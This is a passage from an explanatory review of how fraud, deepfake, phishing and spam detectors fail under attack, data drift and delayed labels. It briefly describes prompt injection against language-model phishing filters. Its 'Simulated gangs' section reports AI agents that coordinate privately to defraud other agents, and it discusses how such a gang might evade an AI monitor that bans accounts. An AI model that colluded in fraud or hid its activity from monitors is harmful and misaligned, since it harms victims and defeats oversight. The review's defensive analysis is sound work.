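Each detector combined a rule that rejected extreme values with either a random forest, which lets many decision trees vote, or a neural network. The researchers tested both types on simulated payments and on about 250,000 real payments that European cardholders made in September 2013. The two types caught similar shares of ordinary frauds, 82% and 81% in the simulated data and 91% and 90% in the real data.

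The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged from the first attempt onwards.

| What the attacker controls | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data: all features | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated data: all features | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated data: the payment only, with both histories hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
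| Simulated data: the payment only, with both histories hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real data: all features | Random forest | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Real data: all features | Neural network | 87% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| Real data: a quarter of the features, with half hidden | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real data: a quarter of the features, with half hidden | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

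The attacker becomes more successful than the averages indicate. In the first row, it succeeded in 370 of its first 1,000 attempts (37%) and about 2,630 of the next 3,000 (88%).

The second pair of rows is probably closest to what a card thief faces. The random forest held up well there. It already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so an attacker that gets 28% of its payments through after 4,000 attempts has learned very little. The neural network caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds but let through 97% of the attacker's payments. Presumably the forest relied more on the customer's and the terminal's history, which the attacker couldn't change.

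The gap was even larger on a third, entirely artificial data set. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the features and half were hidden, it succeeded 3% of the time against the random forest and 96% of the time against the neural network. Both detectors had perfect scores on ordinary test data, so a bank choosing between them on that basis would have had no reason to prefer either.

The setting was unrealistic in several ways:

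- Half of the payments in each data set were fraudulent, compared with about 0.2% at Worldline.
- The attacker learned immediately whether each payment had worked, and no investigator blocked a card later.
- The detectors stayed the same for all 4,000 attempts.
- The owners of the 2013 data had disguised the meaning of most features. The researchers therefore picked at random which ones the attacker could control, so "a quarter of the features" doesn't correspond to anything a thief could actually do.

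Lunghi and colleagues say themselves that FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to any real system. They offer it as a tool for testing detectors.

### Old detectors and new fakes

In deepfake research, the attacks usually come from new video, image or speech generators that weren't built to beat a particular detector. Researchers take a detector that scored well on older fakes and run it on newer ones. They often report the AUC, which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

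*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The material came from 88 websites, in 52 languages. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) covered only speech, and gathered 28 hours of real and fake recordings of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) made its own fakes, using seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to produce 2,420 imitations of 271 real clips of people speaking in public.

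| Test | Detectors | Average AUC on older fakes | Average AUC on newer fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, video | 3 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Chandra and colleagues, audio | 3 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Chandra and colleagues, images | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Li and colleagues, speech | 11 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Shykula and colleagues, video | 9 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

All of these are openly available detectors, used as published or trained on older data. Chandra and colleagues report a fall in AUC of 45% to 50%. Because guessing scores 0.5, the detectors they tested had lost nearly all of their ability, rather than half of it.

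A high score on older fakes didn't predict a good score on newer ones. In Shykula and colleagues' comparison, the detector that did best on the older videos had an AUC of 0.94 on those and 0.50 on the newer ones. One speech detector that Li and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.9999 on a standard 2019 test, 0.97 on a later collection of English recordings from one platform, and 0.51 on their own test.

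Newer generators explain only part of the fall, because the detectors' task also changed. People sent Chandra's team items they found hard to judge, so the collection is probably harder than an average sample. Li's recordings had passed through social media platforms, which compress audio and remove some of the traces that detectors look for. All nine detectors in DF26 were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, whereas the new generators generate the whole scene.

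*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, a 2026 paper, cites a benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most openly available detectors. In Chandra's audio tests, detectors were about 18% less accurate when music played in the background, even after further training on recent fakes.

Commercial detectors did better, though none of the 22 that Chandra and colleagues tried reached 90% accuracy. The best scored 78% on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is inflated because when the labellers couldn't trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

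Some of the commercial detectors' lead may be due to the effort put into tuning them. In Chandra's test, one open image detector, after further training, called every image fake and scored 63%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned the same detector's settings more carefully and got 81%.

### Training on the newer fakes

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on the fakes it misses. Chandra and colleagues trained the open detectors further on 60% of their collection and tested them on the other 40%. The best video detector then reached 75% accuracy and the best audio detector 86%. Both parts come from 2024, so the test doesn't measure how long the improvement lasts.

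To test whether training on one generator's fakes helps a detector catch fakes from others, Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of their nine detectors on videos from HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82. The AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on videos from Grok Imagine 1.0 and from 0.77 to 0.96 on those from Google's Veo 3.1. But it didn't improve on Kling 3.0, and it fell from 0.87 to 0.67 on one type of video from LTX 2.3.

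The choice of generator mattered a lot. Retraining on fakes from Wan 2.2 left the average almost unchanged, but retraining on fakes from LTX 2.3 lowered it to 0.72. A company that retrains its detector on the latest fakes it caught could therefore make the detector worse.

Varied training data seems to help detectors. In *SynthForensics* (2026), seven of nine detectors trained from scratch on the output of four video generators reached an AUC between 0.87 and 0.99, both on those generators and on unseen ones. Training data also mattered for speech detectors. When Li and colleagues trained the same detector design on eight different datasets, its AUC on their new recordings ranged from 0.51 to 0.80.

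None of these generators was designed to avoid detection, so the results don't show how a retrained detector would do against an attacker who knew about it. The 2026 ImageCLEF contest comes closer to testing this. According to *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), some entries generate fake speech and others are built to detect it. Each generator's score is the quality of its speech multiplied by its success in evading the detectors, including those of other contestants. Detector builders don't know in advance which speech systems their detectors will face.

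Training on attacks has a longer history for images and tables of data, where researchers call it adversarial training. It makes a model considerably more robust against the kinds of attack it trained on. But Lunghi and colleagues explain that it usually gives no guarantee against other kinds and tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary cases. A bank would then have more false alarms and missed frauds, even when no one was attacking the model.

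The FRAUD-RLA researchers are trying another approach, training the detector to rely mainly on features the attacker can't see or change. Kantarcioglu and colleagues gave similar advice based on their game.

### Phishing written by language models

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get someone to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient, which used to take a person's time.

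Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent emails to 101 people in four groups. Of those who got ordinary scam emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person helped the AI. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, and each of the higher rates could be off by 20 percentage points either way. The experiment shows convincingly that tailored emails get more clicks than ordinary scams, but it is too small to establish that AI equals the experts.

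In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 7,700 participants. Given only an email address, their system searched for information about its owner and wrote a message. The security company Phishing Tackle reports that personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, advises organisations to assume that such messages will compromise some accounts and to limit the damage in advance.

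Both experiments tested people, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the filters that screen messages before people see them. In *SoK*, a survey they have since updated, they ran ten phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, on messages written by humans and by language models. They used a score that is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for sorting no better than chance. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the language models' messages. The detector that did best on human-written messages scored 0.78 on those and 0.53 on the language models' messages.

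The two kinds of text came from different collections, so something other than the author may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues therefore also had 1,600 phishing messages rewritten in three ways. The best detector scored 0.74 when words were swapped for synonyms, as Dalvi's spammer did in 2004. Its score fell to 0.46 when a language model rewrote the messages more freely. ScamLLM's score fell from 0.57 to 0.01, while the score of SpamAssassin, a long-established filter, rose from 0.23 to 0.42.

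The freely rewritten messages that got past the two best detectors had the same purpose as the originals but used fewer of the stock phrases of phishing, such as urgent deadlines and requests to log in. A detector that looks for those phrases is measuring how closely a message's wording resembles older phishing.

### Language models as phishing filters

A language model can also read incoming mail and judge whether it is phishing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 and found an accuracy of up to 95%. It then tried several attacks, which succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. These included rewriting an email until it passed and prompt injection, which hides instructions to the filter inside the email.

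Prompt injection has no real counterpart in card fraud. It can work because a language model reads the attacker's text in the same form as its own instructions. A payment detector turns every input into numbers, which it cannot read as an instruction to approve the next payment.

Translation caused a different problem, a rise in false alarms. In English, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 89% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate ones. On the same test in Bangla, it caught 100% of phishing emails but wrongly flagged 31% of legitimate ones, and Grok-3 wrongly flagged 44%. Judged only by the share of phishing they caught, the models would seem better in Bangla.

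These recall figures come from very few phishing messages. Each is either 88.9% or 100%, and the published rates would fit a test set of 179 emails, nine of them phishing. In that case, the difference in recall is a single email. The false-positive rates are more reliable, and they would also determine whether the filter was usable. If one email in a thousand were phishing, Claude's English results would give a precision of about 4%, meaning that about 4% of the emails it flagged would be phishing.

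An earlier version of the Heiding study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), has the opposite problem. Its main test of models as detectors used 381 emails, of which only 18 were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail, a rate few companies would accept, would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right.

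### Combining detectors

If two detectors each miss 10% of fakes, using both might reduce the misses to 1%, but only if their errors are independent. If their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to miss the same fakes, the second detector adds little.

In the DF26 results, eight of the nine detectors had an AUC below 0.5 on videos from Grok Imagine 1.0, so they usually rated fakes as more likely to be real than the real videos. The same was true for videos from Veo 3.1. Averaging the nine scores would probably have given the wrong answer with some confidence. The detectors have different designs, but they all learned from the same 2019 collection.

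Phishing detectors' results differ more. On messages written by the Chinese model DeepSeek, the best academic detector in Chen and colleagues' test caught 7%, while another, based on a method called XGBoost, caught 88%. Their overall scores on these messages were almost identical, at about 0.20, so XGBoost presumably flagged a lot of legitimate mail as well. Blocking whatever either detector flags would combine their false alarms as well as their catches.

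People may complement a detector better than a second detector would. Shykula and colleagues showed short, silent clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly technical students, who spotted 53% of the fakes and recognised 76% of the real videos. They spotted only 25% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made from a real first frame, about the same rate at which they called real videos fake, so they apparently couldn't tell these clips from real ones. Yet three of the detectors did fairly well on these clips, with AUCs of around 0.8. In contrast, people spotted 77% of the Grok Imagine fakes, which most detectors rated as more likely to be real than real videos.

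An attacker who knew about the combination would have to fool both people and software. None of these experiments tested that.

### Marking text at its source

A provenance check looks for evidence of where a message came from instead of judging its content. Chen and colleagues describe one version, by Pang and colleagues (2025), that trains a language model to add a hidden tag to its output when a prompt appears to ask for phishing. The model's operator can then recognise the tag and block the message before anyone receives it.

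Tagging avoids the problem of changing style, since the tag stays the same however the message is worded. But it works only if the company running the model takes part. An attacker who knows about the tags can use an openly available model that has none, or might pass the text through a second model to remove them. Of the 18 defences in the survey, only three act on the prompt, and most of the rest have to work from finished text of unknown origin.

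Commercial video generators often add visible or hidden marks too. Shykula and colleagues made sure that their commercial videos had no visible watermarks, so their results show how detectors perform without that help.

### Simulated gangs

In deepfake and phishing tests, detectors usually judge one item at a time. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated the whole course of a scam on a social network. Its benchmark, MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench, covers 28 types of fraud, from fake investments to fake charities. In the main experiment, ten AI agents tried to trick 100 others into sending money. The ten could post publicly, send private messages and coordinate with one another.

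The gang's success varied greatly with the model behind it. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the other agents, those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 17% and those on GPT-4o 4%. Apart from the largest Llama model, the models almost never refused to take part. More capable models generally did better at fraud. All the models tested are now well over a year old, so current ones might do better still if they did not refuse.

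Much of the damage came from cooperation between the agents. When the researchers stopped the DeepSeek-R1 agents from coordinating privately, the share of victims fell from 41% to 17%. When the agents could coordinate, they supported one another's posts in public, and 41% of the victims they contacted heard from at least two of them. A detector that scores each account separately could easily miss this cooperation.

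The success rate also depended on which model the victims ran on. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of victims running on a medium-sized Qwen model, 4% of those on a larger Qwen model and 1% of those on DeepSeek-V3 itself. These percentages measure how often certain models were defrauded, and nobody has shown that people would fall for the same scams at similar rates.

Ren and colleagues then tried three defences against the DeepSeek-V3 gang. With no defence, the gang defrauded 15% of the others in these experiments, a little more than in the main experiment.

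| Defence | Victims | Private conversations that ended in a payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and in private chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| An AI monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All potential victims encouraged to warn one another | 2% | 12.5% |

The rise from 45.8% to 50.0% is thin evidence for the researchers' view that the fraud agents adapted to the warnings. The two rates are consistent with 11 payments in 24 conversations and 10 in 20, and with numbers that small, a single conversation moves the rate by four or five points.

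The monitor's result is more impressive. The monitor, a DeepSeek-V3 model, read each account's public posts and comments, gave the account a risk score and banned it if the score was above a threshold. It caught about three quarters of the fraud agents, even though they ran on the same model, and banned no innocent agents.

But one account in eleven in the test was fraudulent, and only 100 were innocent. A monitor that wrongly bans 1% of innocent accounts would have a fair chance of banning none of those 100. On a network where one account in 1,000 is fraudulent, the same monitor would ban about 13 innocent users for every fraudster.

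The fraud agents also had only their ordinary instructions, which told them to get as much money as possible and did not mention a monitor. The monitor read only public activity, so a gang that knew about it could presumably do more of its work in private messages. The gang would still need some way to attract victims.

### Whether an attack pays

One successful attack in the laboratory proves that a detector has a weakness, but whether criminals would make money from it depends on costs that these tests leave out.

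If each attempt used up a €20 stolen card and each accepted payment brought in €100, the FRAUD-RLA attacker with full control of the simulated payments would at first lose money against the random forest, while it was still learning. Its first 300 attempts would cost €6,000 and bring in €4,500. After 4,000 attempts, it would have spent €80,000 and taken in €300,000.

If the bank retrained its detector after every 300 attempts, and the attacker had to start over each time, the attack would never be profitable. If the bank retrained after every 1,000 attempts, the attacker would make €17,000 per round. Against the neural network, the attacker would make a profit even in the first 300 attempts. The weakness is the same in every case, but the bank's losses would range from almost nothing to very large sums.

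Laboratory results also can't show how common an attack is, although people sometimes use them that way. Chen and colleagues cite a Microsoft blog post for the claim that AI-enabled phishing operations reach click rates of up to 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Both figures exactly match those from Heiding and colleagues' experiment, so they probably describe the behaviour of its 101 recruited participants rather than what criminals achieve.

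## Tests on later data: drift, late labels and misleading scores

Researchers measure how fast a detector gets worse in ordinary use by training it on cases from one period and testing it on cases from later ones. Laboratory attacks don't measure this decline. Some detectors perform almost as well after four years, while others get much worse within one or two.

A low score on later data can come from a flaw in the original test rather than from evaluation decay. If that flaw made the original score too high, the detector may still work as well as it did when it was first tested.

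### Three causes of decline

A fraud detector in effect estimates the odds that a payment with certain features is fraudulent:

odds of fraud = (frauds / genuine payments) × (share of frauds with these features / share of genuine payments with them)

Suppose there is one fraud for every 1,000 genuine payments, and the feature is buying gift cards at night. If 10% of frauds and 0.1% of genuine payments fit that description, the odds are 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, a probability of about 9%. Three kinds of change can make this estimate wrong:

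- **The base rate changes.** If fraud doubles, the true probability rises to about 17%.
- **Ordinary behaviour changes.** If ten times as many customers buy gift cards at night in December, the probability falls to about 1%.
- **Fraudsters react to the detector.** If they notice that the bank blocks these purchases, and only 1% of frauds still fit the description, the probability also falls to about 1%.

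A detector trained in November would still put it at 9% in all three cases.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls drift adversarial if its purpose is to beat the detector, and natural if it has other causes. The paper also describes drift caused by changes to a company's other detectors. If a web shop improves the model that checks logins, that model stops some fraudsters before they reach payment. The model that checks payments then faces a different mix of cases, even though no fraudster has reacted to the payment model.

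### When the share of spam changes

In Fawcett's early study *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a change in the base rate (the share of mail that is spam) could by itself change which filter was best. Fawcett used one man's count of his mail over a month, when spam made up between 32% and 90% of each day's mail.

Suppose a strict filter misses 5% of spam and blocks 2% of legitimate mail, while a lenient one misses 20% and blocks 0.5%. Count each missed spam message as 1 point of harm and each blocked legitimate message as 10. Per 100 messages, the harm is:

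| Share of spam | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 18.5 |

The lenient filter is better on the first day and much worse on the second, though neither filter has changed and no spammer has reacted to either. Fawcett combined spam's share and the weight given to each kind of error into a scale from 0 to 1. With the same 10-to-1 weighting, the changes in spam's share over the month ran from 0.04 to 0.47 on that scale, so a researcher who tested filters at one fixed share of spam could easily pick the wrong one.

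This is the easiest kind of drift to correct, because the owner can move the threshold without retraining the model. But to do that, the owner has to know the current base rate.

### When ordinary customers change

In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured how much in-store payments on Belgian cards differed from one day to another between March and May 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a model to tell which day a payment came from. The more accurate the model was, the more the two days differed.

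The 92 days fell into four groups: working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and school holidays. Nearly all card payments are genuine, so this pattern reflects customers' habits and gives almost no information about fraudsters.

The researchers also trained a fraud detector on one week of payments and tested it on a later week, leaving seven days in between because investigators need about that long to establish which payments were fraudulent. They did this five times, and the detectors' PR-AUC, a score that summarises precision across all levels of recall, ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. The gap between training and testing was the same each time, so ageing can't explain the differences. Someone who saw only the second test week (0.29) and the third (0.13) might have concluded that the detector had lost half its accuracy in a week.

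In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) followed one detector through four successive windows of 59,054 online payments each. Between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted significantly since training, but tests found no change in how the features related to fraud. The detector was an isolation forest, which flags unusual payments without learning from fraud labels. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last, and its PR-AUC fell by 46%.

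The base rate explains some of this, because both scores tend to fall when fraud becomes rarer. But the fraud rate fell only 13%, from 4.32% to 3.75%. A random forest trained on fraud labels showed no significant decline over the same windows. The comparison isn't exact, because Ozechi measured the forest by AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate. Still, a shift in ordinary behaviour probably does more harm to a detector that treats anything unusual as suspicious than to one trained on fraud labels.

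### Years and months later

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 76,577 spam text messages for *SpamDam* that people had reported on Twitter and Weibo between 2018 and 2023. They trained four detectors of the same type, each on data up to a different year, and measured their recall on spam from the first quarter of each later year. Dashes mark years included in the training data.

| Training data up to | 2012 test set | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
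|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 99% | 76% | 78% | 60% | 83% | 71% | 78% |
| 2015 | 98% | 73% | 68% | 52% | 73% | 66% | 70% |
| 2018 | 98% | – | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 2021 | 97% | – | – | – | – | 99.9% | 100% |

The 2012 model lost 23 percentage points by 2018, or nearly four a year if the loss was steady. The 2018 model lost less than one point between 2019 and 2023. On the 2022 messages, a model retrained on data up to 2021 had recall 29 points higher than the 2012 model.

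Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the old models' losses to concept drift, but that doesn't fit the table well. The 2012 model did slightly better in 2023 than in 2018, and the 2015 model did worse than the 2012 one in every later year, despite its newer data. The change of source probably matters more than age. The 2012 collection has only 747 spam messages, all in English, while the later collections come from social media and are in dozens of languages.

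Recall may also overstate how well the newer models work. The social media collection contains only spam, so all the legitimate messages came from the two older collections. A model could catch new spam just by flagging anything unlike old legitimate mail. When the researchers balanced the test set by adding ordinary tweets, a model trained on all four collections wrongly flagged 71% of the legitimate messages.

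Other detectors do seem to age quickly. Some malware generates streams of new domain names so that its operators can stay in contact with it. *DRIFT* (2026) trained three detectors of such names on one year's data and tested them on each later year up to 2025. The share of names they missed rose sharply with the gap in years. Models trained on 2023 data started well but degraded within one or two years, so the paper concludes that yearly retraining improves detection only briefly at best.

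By contrast, *PhishingHook* (2025) found only a slight decline over nine months in the performance of detectors of phishing programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Trained on data from October 2023 to January 2024, the best detector had an average F1 of about 0.89 from February to October 2024.

The difference may be due to how much the attacker can change. A malware author can rewrite the rule that generates names and lose nothing, while a phishing program still has to contain the code that takes the victim's money. This would fit Kantarcioglu and colleagues' advice to choose features that are hard to disguise.

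### How much retraining recovers

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) studied more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. To imitate a sudden change, they joined ten pairs of non-consecutive months, then ran two detectors across each join, retraining both every day. One learned only from delayed labels, and the other also used investigators' recent answers.

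They measured card precision, the share of the 100 cards checked each day that turned out to be compromised. From the first month to the second, it fell by 12.5% for the detector that had only delayed labels and by 7.7% for the one that also had recent answers, so the recent answers prevented about two fifths of the drop.

Some of that loss may be due to changes in the number of compromised cards rather than ageing. If thieves use only 50 cards on a given day and investigators check 100, even a perfect detector can't get above 50% precision. In the researchers' data from 2014 and 2015, card precision peaked in the month with the most compromised cards and was low in the month with the fewest.

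Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, tested detectors on a nine-week sample of 16,140 payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, including 813 frauds. Periodic retraining raised both precision and recall by about 4 percentage points compared with a model that never changed.

Week 8 included a coordinated burst of 206 small frauds. Retraining raised recall on the burst by 9 points, but the retrained model still missed much of it because its training data predated the attack. A language model that read each customer's recent payments beat the static model by 38 points on the burst, though it had seen no labelled examples of it. But it did 16 points worse than the static model on a separate group of 55 high-value frauds.

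*When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model also keeps making decisions while its replacement is in training. Most companies retrain on a fixed schedule, and the paper says this is partly because there is little evidence about when more sophisticated methods work better.

### Was the drift hostile?

None of these results show whether fraudsters were reacting to the detector. In the gift card example, Christmas shopping and an evasive fraudster each lowered the probability from 9% to 1%, so a detector's score could fall in the same way for either reason.

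The content of a message sometimes reveals the sender's motive. Fawcett collected spam with spellings such as "v.ia.g.ra" and with invisible code in the middle of words, tricks whose only purpose is to get past a filter. But he also describes a flood of spam in April 2003 advertising "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards, which changed the vocabulary of spam just as abruptly because senders had a new product to sell.

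Timing is a weaker clue. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, changes to a company's own website tend to cause sudden drift, while fraudsters cause gradual drift as they do more of what works. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old methods to see whether the detector still stops them. But the Coinbase burst was hostile and sudden. Even a hostile burst may not be a reaction to the detector, since the attackers may just have obtained a new batch of accounts. Little is known about how fraudsters respond to detectors, according to the paper.

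Tests on old records are also limited because the fraudsters in them were reacting to whatever detector the company used at the time, not the new one being tested. Tan and colleagues note that their test leaves the stream of payments unchanged, so a payment that the new system would have blocked still appears in the customer's later history. Such tests can measure how a detector copes with changes that would have happened anyway. But they leave out changes the detector itself would provoke, so they probably underestimate how quickly it would lose accuracy against fraudsters who adapt.

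### Labels that arrive late

A company can respond to drift only once it knows which recent payments were fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume a delay of one week in most of their experiments. On 16 March, their detector's training data would look like this:

1. For payments from 1 to 8 March, every payment has a label. The processor counts a payment as genuine if no cardholder has disputed it within the week.
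2. For payments from 9 to 15 March, only the cards that investigators checked have labels, at most 100 a day.
3. The detector uses both sets to score the payments of 16 March.

If a new type of fraud began on 10 March, the detector can only have learned about it from cases that already looked risky enough to check.

To measure the effect of this delay, the researchers trained an ideal detector that received the true label of every recent payment immediately. It did better than the detector whose labels arrived a week late. A detector trained only on investigators' answers also beat the one with late labels at finding the riskiest cards, but it was by far the worst at ranking payments as a whole, because its training data consisted mostly of suspicious ones.

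A week is optimistic. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, a study of online purchases at Microsoft's business partners, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018) write that a chargeback can take weeks or months to reach the merchant. This delay makes recent fraud rates look lower than they are. If half of all chargebacks arrive within a month, a steady fraud rate of 0.2% will look like 0.1% for the most recent month, and a real increase could go unnoticed.

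### Labels that never arrive

Selective labels can badly distort a bank's view of its own detector, since blocked payments never get a label.

Suppose that thieves start using newly registered phones to buy gift cards. In one month they make 300 attempts, and genuine customers make 1,000 purchases of the same kind. The detector blocks 270 of the frauds and 500 of the genuine purchases. The other 30 frauds lead to chargebacks. The bank now has 770 blocked payments with no labels. It can leave them out of its statistics or count them all as fraud, and both choices give wrong answers:

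| | Recall | Precision of the blocks | Fraud rate among these purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 35% | 23% |
| Blocked payments left out | 0% | unknown | 6% |
| Blocked payments counted as fraud | 96% | 100% | 62% |

If the bank leaves them out, it sees 30 frauds of the new type and none that it caught. A detector retrained on these data will also rate such purchases as fairly safe. It may then stop blocking them, and the fraud will come back, much like the cycle in Perdomo and colleagues' example with no stable model.

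If the bank counts every block as a fraud, the detector seems almost perfect, and its 500 false positives become wrong labels in the next round of training. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes this problem for banks that screen applications for new accounts, where false positives make the training labels noisier over time.

Statistical corrections help only in some cases. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried giving more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators rarely check. This made the detector less precise, because the payments most likely to be checked are also the most likely to be fraudulent, and the correction reduced their influence. The same method worked when they selected payments at random from those above €500, so that selection depended only on the amount.

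Tan and colleagues estimate how many blocked payments were fraudulent by looking at payments that scored just below the threshold and went through. This method requires the two groups to be similar, which is hardest to verify when a fraud type is new.

### Letting some cases through

A more reliable remedy is to approve a small random share of payments whatever their score. If the bank in the example approves 10% of the payments it would have blocked, about 77 go through, of which around 27 turn out to be fraudulent and 50 genuine. Multiplying by ten gives 270 frauds and 500 genuine purchases, so the bank gets the true recall of 90% and precision of 35%, within sampling error. For precision, that error is about 11 percentage points either way.

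If each fraud costs €100, this knowledge costs €2,700 a month, less whatever the bank gains from the 50 genuine purchases it would otherwise have blocked. Approving only 1% would cut the cost of fraud to €270, but only about eight payments would go through, far too few for a useful estimate. The random share has to be larger when fraud is rarer.

Fraudsters could also exploit the policy. If the bank draws lots separately for each payment, a thief who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one payment through. Drawing lots once per card would prevent this, though a thief with many cards would still get payments through on some of them.

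*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* suggests cheaper versions that give priority to payments where the expected loss is small or the model is very uncertain. The paper also warns that removing the bias in the labels usually makes a model's predictions more variable, so the model may do worse overall.

Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that always picking the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated probability of fraud. A claim rated at 40% would then be four times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 10%. Testing this properly on real data would require claims that insurers had chosen at random to investigate, which are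 hard to find because insurers normally investigate the most suspicious ones.

### Scores that were wrong from the start

Many published scores are too high because of how researchers divided their data. They usually split the cases at random, for instance 70% for training and 30% for testing, so the detector learns from December's fraud before being tested on November's. If a thief made ten purchases with one card in an afternoon, about seven would be in the training data and three in the test.

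*Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) reviews phishing and spam detectors with reported scores of 97% to nearly 100%. Most of the studies didn't account for changes in phishing over time, and two used fewer than 2,000 messages.

Even research on drift can have this problem. Mao and colleagues show that a model without updates did much worse on data from outside its training period. They added features that track recent fraud rates, such as the rate for each product. With 0.5% of legitimate purchases wrongly flagged, the new features raised the share of fraud caught by 2% for one business partner and 12% for another. But those figures come from a random 70/30 split, so they don't measure how well the new model would do on later data.

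Another cause is leakage, where the training data contain information the detector wouldn't have in real use. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed card numbers from their features for this reason. In historical data, the same card may have several frauds on different days, and a detector that knows the card number can catch the later ones just by recognising the card. In reality, the bank blocks the card after discovering the first fraud, so the later ones wouldn't happen.

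A less obvious leak comes from artificial frauds. Because real frauds are rare, researchers often use a method called SMOTE, which creates new examples by blending similar real ones. It might, for instance, create a €105 fraud from two of €100 and €110. If researchers do this before splitting the data, the €105 fraud may end up in the training data and the €110 one in the test, so the detector has in effect already seen part of the test.

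*Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) calls balancing the data before the split the most common flaw in card fraud research. The paper presents a simple neural network deliberately built with this flaw and predicts that it would outscore many published methods. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found a similar effect in data on customers who leave a phone company. Applying SMOTE before the split inflated the score, but giving more weight to the rare cases at the same stage did not. The paper also cites a survey that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields.

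Even when there is no leakage, a recall figure can mislead if it's reported without the number of false alarms. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, the same system's recall was 26% when it could send 1% of legitimate sessions for review and 69% when it could send 20%. A company could therefore hide a detector's decline by steadily lowering the threshold, which would keep recall the same while giving investigators more and more false alarms.

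Old public datasets make these problems harder to notice. Almost all research on spam text messages has used the 2012 collection, which has 747 spam messages. Part of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' card data from 2013 became a public benchmark, and in 2025 FRAUD-RLA still used payments from that year. Tan and colleagues add that public fraud datasets are usually synthetic or heavily anonymised, and lack the customer histories and late-arriving labels of a real payment system. A detector can therefore get an excellent score on these datasets without being tested on new types of fraud or on labels delayed until a chargeback.

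## Field experiments and reports from deployed anti-abuse systems

A company that deploys a new detector can see how attackers react to it, which tests on old records can't show. It can also run a randomised experiment, in which randomly chosen accounts get the new detector and the rest keep the old one. Few companies publish such experiments, and most publish a percentage with little explanation of how they got it.

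### How Meta's system chooses a response

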